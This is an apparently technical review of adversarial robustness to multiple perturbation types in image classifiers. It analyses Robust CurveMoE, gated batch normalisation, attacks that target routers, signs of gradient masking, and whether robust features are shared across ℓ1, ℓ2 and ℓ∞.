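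Attacking a new network at every step is expensive, so Zhang and Wang update only 30% of the numbers in ω. They choose those with the largest squared gradients before curve training begins. A theorem gives the reasoning:

$$J(\omega_S) - J(\omega^*) \le \frac{L}{2}\,\big\|P_S^{\perp}\Delta^*\big\|_2^2 .$$

J is the training loss over the curve, ω* is the result of updating every parameter, and ω_S is the best result with some parameters frozen. Δ* is the change that full training would make to ω, and P_S^⊥Δ* is the part of that change that freezing prevents. L limits how quickly the gradient of J can change. Freezing parameters that would hardly have changed therefore does little harm.

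The evidence that a large gradient at the start predicts a large movement later comes from an experiment, not from the theorem. Compared with full updating, updating only the chosen 30% lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points on clean images and the three attack types, while updating a random 30% lowered it by up to 4.6 points.

Partial updating shortened curve training by about 36%. Updating half of the parameters saved almost as much, 35%, presumably because most of the remaining time goes into the attacks. The saving is small relative to the whole procedure. On CIFAR-100, training the curve takes 50 epochs, while training each of the two endpoints takes 150.

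### Which networks become experts

Zhang and Wang sample networks at regular intervals along the curve and test them on validation images, which they keep separate from the training images. If A_p(t) is the accuracy against type p of the network at position t, they keep only the positions where

$$\min_p A_p(t) \ \ge\ \max_{t'}\,\min_p A_p(t') - \tau .$$

The left side is a network's accuracy against its hardest perturbation type. The tolerance τ is how many points this accuracy may fall below that of the best network on the curve, and Zhang and Wang set it to 2. From the networks that remain, they select the most accurate one separately for clean images, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

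The following invented accuracies show how the rule works.

| Position t | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Hardest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ℓ1 endpoint) | 60 | 30 | 33 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 24 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 19 | 35 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.75 | 56 | 18 | 37 | 18.5 | 18 |
| 1 (ℓ∞ endpoint) | 55 | 8 | 33 | 20 | 8 |

The best figure in the last column is 18, so a tolerance of 2 keeps the three middle networks and excludes both endpoints. The clean and ℓ1 experts both come from t = 0.25, and the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ experts from t = 0.75. The rule allows such duplicates, so a strict tolerance can leave fewer than four distinct experts at the start. With a tolerance of 10, both endpoints would qualify, and the ℓ1 expert would reach 30% against ℓ1 attacks but only 8% against ℓ∞ attacks.

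A looser tolerance gives better results on ordinary tests. On CIFAR-100, raising it from 2 to 10 points increased accuracy from 58.3% to 62.7% on clean images, from 28.4% to 31.7% against ℓ1 and from 19.7% to 22.3% against ℓ∞. On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy against ℓ∞ rose from 42.0% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang still prefer the strict setting because the looser ones do worse against an attack that steers images towards the ℓ1 expert.

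### Three layers with four versions each

Zhang and Wang choose which layers get separate experts by measuring how strongly the loss responds to each layer's parameters. They score each layer by its average squared gradient per parameter, so that a layer doesn't score higher just for being large. They then average the scores over the three norms and select the top three layers. At each selected layer, the experts are the corresponding layers of the four chosen networks.

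All the other layers come from one network on the curve. Of the candidates that pass the tolerance test, it is the one whose parameters are closest on average to those of the four specialists. This choice is meant to keep the expert layers compatible with the rest of the network, since an expert layer taken from a very different network would receive features unlike those it had learned to process.

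Copying only parts of the network adds far fewer parameters than copying all of it. The ImageNet-100 experiments use ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The standard version has about 5.5 million parameters in 12 blocks. Each block contains a two-layer network with about 296,000 parameters, which is the part that Robust CurveMoE can split. Adding three copies of this part in each of three blocks adds about 2.7 million parameters, compared with 16.6 million for three extra copies of the whole network.

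The default of three expert layers is a compromise between accuracy and computation. With five, union accuracy rose from 18.2% to 19.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.7% to 42.9% on ImageNet-100. With seven, it fell slightly on both, and training on CIFAR-100 took 35.5 hours instead of 14.6.

### Fine-tuning the assembled network

The assembled network has never been trained as a whole. Only four of its 64 pathways take all three expert layers from the same specialist, and even those pass through shared layers that may come from a different network. The routers are also new. Zhang and Wang therefore train the experts and routers together and keep all the shared layers fixed. The loss is

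$$0.4\,L_{\text{clean}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{robust}},$$

where MSD supplies the perturbations for the second part. This takes another 50 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet-100.

Neither part of Robust CurveMoE's loss uses perturbation-type labels. In gated batch normalisation, by contrast, the gates learn from such labels, and RoME's loss compares the gates' behaviour across types. An expert in Robust CurveMoE is an "ℓ1 expert" only because of where its initial parameters came from. Fine-tuning can change those parameters, and a router may send ℓ1 images to other experts if that lowers the loss. Zhang and Wang don't report how often each router picks each expert for each perturbation type, so it is unclear how much of the original specialisation remains.

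They also tried two common additions to training expert layers, a warm-up stage for the router and a load-balancing loss, but neither helped consistently. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy was 18.9% with warm-up, 18.4% with load balancing and 18.2% with neither, differences within the reported variation. In *Robust Experts* (2025), which studied a single norm, a balancing loss even made routing collapse onto a few overused experts.

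### How well Robust CurveMoE scores

Zhang and Wang measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that need no tuning. On CIFAR-100, they used WideResNet-28-10, a wide convolutional network, and the usual CIFAR-10 radii. On ImageNet-100, the radii were 75 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 4/255 for ℓ∞. They compared Robust CurveMoE with MSD and with ERMC, their name for the baseline from Wang and colleagues' work on robust mode connectivity. Ren Wang co-wrote both papers. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

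| Data | Method | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ERMC | 55.65 | 17.42 | 35.90 | 18.32 | 15.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.72 | 24.85 | 33.16 | 17.63 | 15.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 58.34 | 28.40 | 36.48 | 19.71 | 18.23 |
| ImageNet-100 | ERMC | 67.22 | 42.18 | 50.68 | 40.46 | 37.52 |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.90 | 62.10 | 49.80 | 38.20 | 35.84 |
| ImageNet-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 73.58 | 67.62 | 54.34 | 41.96 | 39.65 |

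Robust CurveMoE has the highest score in every column. Its union accuracy is 2.37 points higher than ERMC's on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points higher on ImageNet-100. If the reported variation is a standard deviation over repeated runs, the lead is about three times the two methods' combined variation on CIFAR-100 and about twice on ImageNet-100, so the ImageNet-100 lead is less certain.

Deploying only one point on the curve limits ERMC. It searches for the point where the hardest perturbation type does least damage, so its accuracies against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are, as expected, within 2 points of each other on both datasets. Moving towards the ℓ1 end would raise accuracy against ℓ1 but lower it against ℓ∞. Robust CurveMoE avoids much of this trade-off. It gains 11.0 points against ℓ1 on CIFAR-100 and 25.4 on ImageNet-100, and also improves slightly against ℓ∞.

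Most of the gain against ℓ1 attacks does not carry over to accuracy against the union of attacks. Robust CurveMoE is least accurate against ℓ∞ attacks on both datasets, which limits its union accuracy, and its ℓ∞ accuracy is only 1.4 to 1.5 points above ERMC's. A defender who cares about the worst case would get more from a better ℓ∞ expert than from further improvement against ℓ1.

The experiments also don't show how much routing contributes. Robust CurveMoE gets an extra stage of training with a loss that includes clean images, which could raise accuracy even without separate experts. The experiments don't compare it with a single network from the curve that has the same three layers fine-tuned for the same number of epochs on the same loss. Using five expert layers instead of three improves the results, which suggests that the added parameters help, but it also means that fine-tuning can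 adjust more of the network.

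## Does routing hold up when the attacker targets the router?

A router gives the attacker a second target, and published tests suggest it can be a serious weakness. When Zhang and Wang attacked the routers and one expert in Robust CurveMoE together, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 14.6%, below the union accuracy of the single networks in their comparison. Liu and colleagues report that gated batch normalisation withstands attacks on its gates, but their attack did less damage than an ordinary one. Both tests used adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

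### When an attacker beats hard routing

Suppose a hard router k* sends each image to one of several experts M_k, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The attacker defeats the system on an image x with label y if

$$k^*(x+\delta)=k \quad\text{and}\quad M_k(x+\delta)\neq y \qquad\text{for some } \delta\in S \text{ and some } k .$$

To succeed, a single perturbation must both lead the router to choose an expert and make that expert misclassify the image. The attacker may use any expert, including the right one.

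An image is safe whatever the router does only if every expert classifies it correctly under every perturbation in S. Experts that fail on different images therefore give an attacker who can influence the routing more ways to succeed, whereas in a voting ensemble those differences help because the other models can outvote the one that is wrong. For example, if two experts each resist ℓ∞ attacks on 20% of images, the robust accuracy guaranteed under any routing is 20% if those are the same images and 0% if the two sets don't overlap.

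In an invented example with 100 images under ℓ∞ attack, the ℓ∞ expert classifies 50 correctly, the ℓ1 expert 10, and a single network trained on every perturbation type 40. With a perfect router, the system would classify 10 more images correctly than the single network. If the attacker steers a random quarter of the images to the ℓ1 expert, the system classifies 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40 correctly, the same as the single network.

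A sensible attacker would need to steer far fewer images. A direct attack on the ℓ∞ expert already defeats half of the images, so steering matters only for the other 50. Success on 10 of those would leave 40 surviving. If the attacker could steer every image without weakening the attack, at most 10 would survive.

### Attacking the router and the expert together

An ordinary attack on the complete system can easily miss these failures. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and with hard routing only one expert produces the answer. The gradient shows how to make that expert's answer worse but not how to reach a different expert, because the router's choice stays the same until two scores cross and then switches abruptly. The attack can cross that boundary only by accident. Attacking each expert separately may also fail, because the router may send the perturbed image to a different expert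 that classifies it correctly.

A joint attack avoids both problems. It picks a target expert k and maximises two terms at once:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\; L\big(M_k(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\log \pi_k(x+\delta).$$

The first term is the expert's classification loss. The second rises as the router gives expert k more weight π_k. These weights change smoothly even though the router's final choice does not, so the second term provides a usable gradient.

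The number λ balances the two aims. If it is too small, the perturbation fools expert k but the router sends the image to another expert. If it is too large, the image reaches expert k, which classifies it correctly. A thorough attacker therefore tries several values of λ for every expert, runs each perturbed image through the complete system, and counts the attack as successful if the system misclassifies any of them.

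The number of targets grows quickly in a network with several expert layers. Robust CurveMoE has 64 pathways, so a complete search over three norms would take 192 joint attacks per image for each value of λ. With gated batch normalisation, a ResNet-20 has 19 gates with four branches each. If every gate picked one branch, there would be about 275 billion combinations, too many to try one by one.

Soft routing is easier to attack with gradients than hard routing because the mixture weights vary smoothly with the image. The gradient of the whole system's loss therefore includes the effect of a perturbation on those weights. If that gradient is reliable, PGD can shift the weights towards a weak expert without a separate routing term.

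### What it costs to fool the router

Maini and colleagues prove that an attacker who faces PROTECTOR must trade off fooling the perturbation classifier against fooling the specialist behind it, and they conclude that strong attacks on the whole pipeline are hard to make. Intuitively, a perturbation that looks like ℓ1, for example, goes to the specialist trained most heavily against ℓ1.

A simple case shows what the size of this trade-off depends on. Suppose the attacker has an ℓ2 budget, and the router and the specialist both behave linearly near the image. The router switches to a weak specialist once the perturbation has moved a distance a in one direction. That specialist makes an error once the perturbation has moved a distance b in another direction. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and neither aim is achieved automatically on the way to the other, the shortest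 perturbation that does both has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2+b^2-2\rho ab}{1-\rho^2}} .$$

If a and b are both 0.3 and the ℓ2 limit is the usual 0.5, the attacker can easily achieve either aim alone. Achieving both takes a perturbation of length 0.35 if the directions are 60 degrees apart. If they are perpendicular, it takes 0.42, which is still within the limit. At 120 degrees it takes 0.60, so the attack fails.

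The attacker faces some trade-off between fooling the router and fooling the specialist in all three cases, but it protects the image only in the last one. Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, and the attacker can then fool both whenever fooling each alone takes no more than about 70% of the budget. The trade-off gives strong protection only if the changes that fool the router work against the changes that fool the specialist.

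That cannot be true of all data, because the attacker gives up nothing in Tramèr and Boneh's toy problem. The proof for PROTECTOR must therefore rely on a property that their problem lacks, and trained routers and specialists may lack it too.

A similar guarantee has failed to carry over to deep networks before. URejectron is a defence that trains a discriminator to detect and reject suspicious inputs. Its theory covers classifiers of limited complexity. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) attacked it using deep networks and small perturbations, a setting the theory does not cover. Some imperceptibly perturbed images passed the discriminator and were misclassified. Others were rejected even though the underlying classifier would have labelled them correctly. URejectron rejects inputs instead of routing them, but an attacker against PROTECTOR must also satisfy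 one network while fooling another, as in the first of these attacks.

### Robust CurveMoE's weakest expert

Zhang and Wang ran a joint attack on their own design. They used ℓ∞ perturbations and targeted the ℓ1 expert, the one most likely to be weak against them. The attack raises the expert's classification loss and adds a routing loss, weighted at 0.8, that pushes the routers to select that expert.

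They repeated the test with three settings of the tolerance, which controls how specialised the experts may be. The strictest setting is 2. The table compares the percentage of images classified correctly under the targeted attack with the percentage under AutoAttack for ℓ∞.

| Data | Tolerance | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | Targeted attack, ℓ∞ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 19.71 | 14.58 | 5.13 |
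| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 21.45 | 9.96 | 11.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 22.29 | 9.74 | 12.55 |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 41.96 | 38.18 | 3.78 |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 | 42.85 | 31.79 | 11.06 |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 | 47.53 | 15.67 | 31.86 |

As the tolerance grows, accuracy rises under AutoAttack and falls under the targeted attack. On ImageNet-100, someone who chose the tolerance using AutoAttack would pick the loosest of the three settings, which has by far the lowest accuracy when the attacker targets the ℓ1 expert. None of AutoAttack's component attacks searches for a change of expert, though Square Attack, which uses no gradients, could find one by chance.

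These results support Zhang and Wang's preference for the strict setting, but they also undermine the main claim for Robust CurveMoE. Both columns concern ℓ∞ perturbations, so if the perturbation limits were the same, the strict version's true ℓ∞ accuracy on CIFAR-100 is at most 14.58%. Its union accuracy can't be higher than that either, although it is reported as 18.23%. Both baselines score above 14.58%, and the reported lead of 2.37 points over ERMC (15.86%) becomes a deficit of at least 1.28 points.

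On ImageNet-100, the same reasoning puts Robust CurveMoE's union accuracy at 38.18% at most, compared with 37.52% for ERMC. Its lead shrinks from 2.13 points to at most 0.66, less than the variation of 0.96 that Zhang and Wang report for ERMC. It could still be up to 2.34 points ahead of MSD. The baselines faced only AutoAttack, but the comparison is reasonable because AutoAttack was designed for ordinary networks and the baselines have no router to attack.

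The figure probably measures the complete system's answers, since Zhang and Wang present the test as an attack on routing and classification together. But they call the figure "targeted-expert accuracy" and don't report how often the routers actually selected the ℓ1 expert. If it counts that expert's answers even on images that the routers sent elsewhere, the complete system may do better than this conclusion implies.

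The targeted attack may also understate the danger, because it tests only one combination of perturbation type and expert out of many. An ℓ1 attack that steers images to the ℓ∞ expert would be an obvious next test, since most of Robust CurveMoE's improvement over ERMC is against ℓ1. The published results also don't include a targeted attack on the version with five expert layers, which has the highest union accuracy under AutoAttack.

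### An attack on the gates that repaired the images

Liu and colleagues also tried to fool the routers in gated batch normalisation. They made ordinary ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial examples for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, then changed them so that the gates in all 19 layers would predict the wrong perturbation type. After this change, the network still classified between 71.4% and 73.2% of the images correctly, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it remains robust against an adaptive attack.

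However, ordinary PGD attacks on the same network leave accuracy at 58.5% for ℓ1, 69.5% for ℓ2 and 60.1% for ℓ∞, so the attack on the gates was weaker than the attacks it started from. Its second stage kept only the routing term of the joint objective. With no term to keep the classification wrong, this stage presumably undid some of the damage from the first. The result shows that fooling the gates does not by itself fool the classifier, but a real attacker would try to fool both.

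The attack misled many of the gates. The first gate's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 48.2% on ℓ1 images and from 88.7% to 54.7% on ℓ2 images, but only from 84.8% to 70.2% on ℓ∞ images. At the last gate, accuracy was about 40% for ℓ1 and ℓ2 and 60% for ℓ∞. Liu and colleagues stress that some gates kept fairly high accuracy. They suggest that an attacker with a limited budget will struggle to fool every gate because each layer uses different features.

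However, an attacker may not need to fool all the gates. The attack needs only enough wrong normalisation to cause a misclassification, and the early layers seem to matter most in this design. On ℓ1 images, the gates in those layers were already wrong about half the time.

The result may also mean that choosing the right branch matters less in this network than its design suggests, since accuracy remained above 70% even though many gates misidentified the perturbation type. If so, an attacker would gain little by targeting the gates, but it would also be harder to explain the network's high robustness by its routing.

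### Signs of misleading gradients

The ordinary attacks on gated batch normalisation produced strange results. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly under several ℓ∞ attacks, for gated networks of three designs and for the ResNet-20 trained with MSD. FGSM takes a single full-size step along the sign of the gradient. MI-FGSM takes ten smaller steps with momentum, so each step also follows the gradients from earlier steps. SPSA and NATTACK have no access to gradients and use the network's outputs on many slightly altered images instead.

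| Attack | Gated ResNet-20 | Gated VGG-16 | Gated WideResNet-28-10 | MSD, ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 1 step | 56.0 | 57.4 | 58.1 | 46.4 |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 72.9 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 45.3 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 58.1 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 42.6 |
| SPSA | 69.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 44.9 |
| NATTACK | 64.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 45.1 |
| AutoAttack | 50.9 | 51.9 | 52.4 | 38.1 |

In all three gated networks, the one-step attack does more damage than PGD with a thousand steps. With reliable gradients, PGD should do at least as much damage, because it takes far more steps and the ball it searches includes the one-step perturbation. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner listed this kind of reversal as a sign of gradient masking.

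The reversal alone is fairly weak evidence. The gap in the gated ResNet-20 is only 2.1 points, and a ResNet-20 trained by averaging shows a similar reversal of half a point. The averaging network also does worse against SPSA (33.2%) than against PGD (40.4%), so the PGD attack may have been weak against networks in general.

The MI-FGSM result is harder to dismiss. The attack leaves the gated ResNet-20 with 16.9 points more accuracy than FGSM does, yet it was stronger than FGSM against each of the other ten ResNet-20 networks that Liu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. The same contrast appears with VGG-16 and WideResNet-28-10. MI-FGSM's momentum relies on earlier gradients remaining informative. If the gates change the normalisation as the perturbation grows, those gradients may point in an unhelpful direction, although nobody has tested that explanation.

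A similar anomaly appears in the ℓ1 results. The Brendel & Bethge attack (BBA) starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. Against the gated ResNet-20, BBA was weaker than ℓ1 PGD, leaving 69.1% accuracy compared with 58.5%. BBA was the stronger attack against all ten other networks. So two attacks that use gradients in quite different ways are both unusually ineffective against this design.

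The individual attacks in AutoAttack also succeed on different images. The gated ResNet-20 keeps between 58.9% and 70.2% accuracy under each attack alone, but only 50.9% of images withstand all of them. Each attack must therefore have missed many perturbations that another found, and further attacks would probably find more. The gap is smaller for TRADES, a single network with a different form of adversarial training, which keeps 47.4% accuracy under the strongest individual attack and 45.1% under the combination.

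That comparison calls for some caution because the AutoAttack results contain errors. Accuracy under the full set of attacks cannot be higher than accuracy under any one of them, but it is for four of the eleven networks on CIFAR-10. The largest discrepancy is for the two-branch network with a learned gate, which has 14.5% accuracy under Square Attack and 40.8% under the full set. The figures for the gated ResNet-20 are at least consistent with each other.

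The evidence makes gradient masking likely but doesn't prove it. The reported union accuracy of 48.7% on CIFAR-10 should count as an upper limit. The true figure could be slightly or much lower, and the published attacks can't show which.

### Why early ℓ1 attacks were weak

Some attacks were too weak even against undefended networks. An undefended ResNet-20 should have almost no accuracy under attack. BBA reduces its accuracy to 0.0%, but the network keeps 31.7% under Liu and colleagues' ℓ1 PGD attack and 32.1% under their ℓ2 PGD attack. On MNIST, an undefended network keeps 64.2% under ℓ∞ PGD but 0.0% under AutoAttack. High scores under these PGD attacks are therefore poor evidence of robustness.

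The problem is especially serious for ℓ1. In 2021, Croce and Hein traced the weakness of standard ℓ1 attacks to the limits on pixel values. Early attacks projected the perturbation onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped each pixel value to the range from 0 to 1, which could leave most of the allowed perturbation unused.

Suppose an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 12 tries to raise four pixel values by 3 each. If each value starts at 0.6, it can rise only to 1, so each change shrinks to 0.4 and the perturbation's ℓ1 size falls to 1.6, leaving nearly 87% of the budget unused. An attacker who accounted for the pixel limits from the start would spread the budget over more values. If every value starts at 0.6, the largest possible change to each is a decrease of 0.6, so using the full budget requires changing at least 20 values. Croce and Hein's stronger attack searches only perturbations that satisfy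 both the ℓ1 budget and the pixel limits.

Liu and colleagues' settings may have weakened the attack further. On CIFAR-10, the attack took 50 steps with a step size of 0.05. If 0.05 is the ℓ1 length of each step, the attack could move at most 2.5 from its starting point, although the allowed ball had a radius of 12. If 0.05 is the change to each selected value, the attack could move further.

Training against a weak attack also does harm. Liu and colleagues trained their ℓ1 specialist against this PGD attack. It keeps 70.3% accuracy under that attack, the highest of the eleven networks, but only 22.4% under BBA. This gap strengthens the suspicion that the weak training attack caused the specialist's poor results. The ℓ1 branch in gated batch normalisation trained on the same kind of perturbations, so its robustness to stronger ℓ1 attacks is also in doubt.

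### Choosing the branch by hand

Liu and colleagues expected the objection about masked gradients and tried to answer it, in part with a test in which the attacker bypasses the gates. The attacker switches on one branch in every layer, runs PGD through that fixed network, and then passes the perturbed images to the gated ResNet-20. The gates therefore cannot distort the gradients used to make the perturbation. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly.

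| Attack | Through the gates | Clean branch | ℓ1 branch | ℓ2 branch | ℓ∞ branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ1 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 56.4 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 60.1 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 59.2 |

For each norm, an attack that bypasses the gates does the most damage when it uses the branch trained on that norm, but it beats an attack through the gates by only 0.9 to 2.1 points. This small gap is the best evidence in the design's favour, because bypassing the gates should have helped the attacker much more if they were severely distorting the gradients.

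The test is not decisive, because the fixed-branch attack has the weaknesses of PGD. Its ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions are weak enough to leave an undefended network with nearly a third of its accuracy. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 50.9%, well below the 59.2% that remains after the best fixed-branch attack. A perturbation made through one fixed branch also may not work against the blend of branches that the gated network uses. Finally, the test reports each branch separately, so it doesn't cover an attacker who tries all four on each image and keeps whichever succeeds. That attacker would lower accuracy at least as much as the best single-branch attack, and possibly much more.

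Replacing the soft gates with hard ones changed accuracy under the three PGD attacks by at most 0.3 points, which is consistent with the fixed-branch test. PGD can follow gradients through soft gates but not through a hard choice. If Liu and colleagues attacked each version separately, the gradients through the soft gates barely helped PGD. Either an attacker gains little by changing the gate values, or PGD failed to find the changes that would help.

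Their other reply relies on attacks that don't use the network's gradients, which masking cannot directly weaken. On CIFAR-10, the gated ResNet-20 keeps 69.8% accuracy under SPSA and 64.2% under NATTACK, both higher than under PGD. Under the ℓ2 boundary attack, which uses only the network's final predictions, it keeps 73.2%. None of these results suggests masking, but searching 3,072 dimensions without gradients is difficult, so failing to find a perturbation is weak evidence that none exists.

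The results under Square Attack are less favourable. It reduces the gated network's accuracy on MNIST to 79.3%, compared with 80.9% and 88.4% under the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet it reduces accuracy to 39.4%, compared with 43.8% under the stronger PGD version. On CIFAR-10 accuracy under Square Attack is 60.3%, which is between the two PGD results. A gradient-free attack that reduces accuracy more than gradient-based ones, as Square Attack does on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, is another recognised sign of gradient masking.

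### Whether the router or the experts are weaker

An attack on a routed system could succeed because the router is easy to mislead or because the experts classify misrouted images poorly. Most studies of this have used a single perturbation type. According to Zhang and Wang's summary, Puigcerver and colleagues found in 2022 that mixtures of experts can be more robust than ordinary networks that use about as much computation.

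AdvMoE, a 2023 method for training robust mixture-of-experts convolutional networks, treats the robustness of the router and the experts as separate problems and alternates between adversarially training each. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, the experts were more vulnerable to attack than the router.

These results don't transfer easily to several perturbation types. When all the experts have trained against the same attack, sending an image to the wrong one often makes little difference. But experts trained for different norms can differ in accuracy by more than 50 points under the same attack, as Croce and Hein's specialists do under ℓ1 attacks, so a router that is good enough for one perturbation type could be a serious weakness with three.

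In Robust CurveMoE, the damage depends strongly on the pool of experts. The attack and the training procedure were the same in all three settings, but on ImageNet-100 the accuracy under the targeted attack was 22.5 points lower at a tolerance of 10 than at 2. When the experts are more specialised, each routing mistake lowers accuracy more. The routers may also be easier to steer, because each setting needed its own routers, and those trained with more specialised experts may have learned to react more strongly to the image. Separating the two effects would require counting how often the attack reached the ℓ1 expert in each setting.

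The alternative to making the experts more alike is to make the router harder to fool. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks* tested its small detector, SimCat, under adaptive attacks and found that adversarial training made its detection more robust to them. But a router for several norms has to identify the type of attack, or at least choose an expert that can handle it, while the attacker tries to prevent this. Identifying the type is harder than detecting an attack. In the ImageNet test with eight kinds of attack, SimCat identified the right one a little over 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

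## What do these designs show about shared and separate features?

The published results are best explained by a large set of features that help against every ℓp perturbation, plus a small set specific to each type. Robustness to ℓ2 seems to need almost no features of its own, while robustness to ℓ1 and robustness to ℓ∞ trade off against each other. Most of the evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from tests that used weak attacks.

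### Two hypotheses

According to the separate-domain hypothesis, each perturbation type produces its own distribution of images, and a network needs different parameters to handle each one. According to the shared-feature hypothesis, most of what makes a network robust to one type also makes it robust to the others, and only a small part has to differ. If θ_p stands for the best parameters against type p, both fit the formula

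$$\theta_p = \theta_0 + \Delta_p,$$

where θ₀ is common to all types. The dispute is over how large Δ_p is, and in which layers.

The two hypotheses predict different results in several experiments.

| Experiment | If types are separate domains | If features are mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one type out of training | Little robustness to that type | Much of the robustness remains |
| Add another type to training | The other types lose robustness | The other types lose little or gain |
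| Let experts train freely | Each expert specialises | Experts learn the same things |
| Average the weights of specialists | The result is robust to nothing | The result is partly robust to all |

The separate-domain hypothesis combines a claim about images with a claim about parameters, and the first can be true without the second. For example, photographs taken by day and by night follow different distributions, but a network can use the same shapes to recognise a bicycle in both. Gates that can identify the perturbation type therefore support only the claim about images. Tramèr and Boneh's toy problem supports the claim about parameters, but only for artificial data.

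Gated batch normalisation is a compromise between the two hypotheses. Liu and colleagues assume that a layer's weights encode information about the objects in the images, while its normalisation statistics encode information about the domain. They separate only the statistics, so their design would make little sense if each perturbation type needed its own filters.

### What the statistics show

The main empirical support for separate domains is that the four kinds of image produce different normalisation statistics. Liu and colleagues show this for 16 randomly chosen channels in an early layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network. The first layer is the exception, although the gate is most accurate there.

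Liu and colleagues don't explain the similarity in the first layer, but much of it follows from the small size of the perturbations. Values in CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of about 0.25. An ℓ∞ perturbation that moves each value up or down by 0.03, independently of the image, barely changes the mean and raises the variance by only (0.03/0.25)², or 1.4%. Filters that respond to fine detail would amplify the perturbation, but the first layer's output still depends mostly on the image.

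Later layers respond more strongly because the attacker chose the perturbation to change the features that decide the class. This would happen even if all the features were shared. For example, an ℓ∞ attack might raise a "dog" feature by 2 units and an ℓ1 attack might raise it by 1. The two attacks would then produce different statistics in the same useful feature, so a difference in statistics doesn't show that a network needs separate features.

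Another experiment by Liu and colleagues makes separate statistics look less important. When they put a gated block into only one layer of VGG-16, it worked best in the first layer, where it gave considerable robustness. The branches in that layer barely differ, so something other than separate statistics must explain most of the result. A gate's mistakes may do the least harm where its branches agree, but that can't be the whole explanation, because robustness rose as Liu and colleagues added gated blocks to more layers.

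Extra sets of statistics do not guarantee robustness. Mode normalisation, an earlier method, also keeps several means and variances per channel, but it groups similar images without being told the perturbation type. Liu and colleagues gave it two groups and trained it on the same mixture of images as the averaging network. Its union accuracy was 13.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 28.2% for averaging, and 0.0% on MNIST, compared with 29.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet it did slightly better than averaging, with 6.7% against 4.6%. Separate statistics can help only if the images are divided in a useful way, and mode normalisation's groups may depend more on image content than on the perturbations.

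Liu and colleagues also looked for signs that their branches give later layers similar features for different perturbation types. They took 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class, attacked each under the three norms, and plotted the features in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar points together. A clean image and its attacked versions tended to lie close together after a gated layer but stayed far apart after an ordinary normalisation layer. If a shift and a change of scale are enough to align the features, the filters after that layer can work for every perturbation type, as the shared-feature hypothesis predicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because t-SNE distorts distances and the plot covers one class at one layer.

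### Separate statistics or separate scale and shift?

A normalisation branch can hold a mean and variance, which it computes from its inputs, and a scale γ and shift β, which it learns. Researchers disagree about which pair matters in networks with separate branches for clean and adversarial images. Xie and Yuille credited the separate means and variances.

Test scores alone cannot settle the dispute, because either kind of parameter can imitate the other once training is over. Suppose branch k stores a mean μ_k and a standard deviation σ_k, and all branches share γ and β. A network with one shared mean μ and standard deviation σ computes exactly the same output if it gives branch k the scale and shift

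$$\gamma_k = \gamma\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \beta_k = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mu-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The invented channel from the discussion of gated batch normalisation illustrates this. Its ℓ∞ branch has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. With γ = 2 and β = 0.1, the branch turns a feature of 2.4 into −0.5. The mixed statistics, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.87, give the same output with γ = 1.87 and β = −0.9.

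The statistics are computed from the images and normalise each branch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences between the branches. The scale and shift are learned by minimising the loss, so they can restore differences where they help. An experiment that tests either kind of parameter therefore has to separate it while sharing the other.

*Towards Understanding Dual BN in Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) concludes that separate batch-normalisation scale and shift parameters matter more than separate statistics. It also argues that clean and adversarial images differ less than the usual explanation assumes, and that the two branches serve two tasks more than two domains. On this view, a network needs some separate parameters because classifying clean images accurately and resisting perturbations are different tasks, even if the images are quite similar.

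That work compares clean images with adversarial ones, so it doesn't show whether ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are also separate tasks. Gated batch normalisation could have provided evidence on this, but Liu and colleagues never compare separate statistics with separate scale and shift parameters.

### Leaving one perturbation type out

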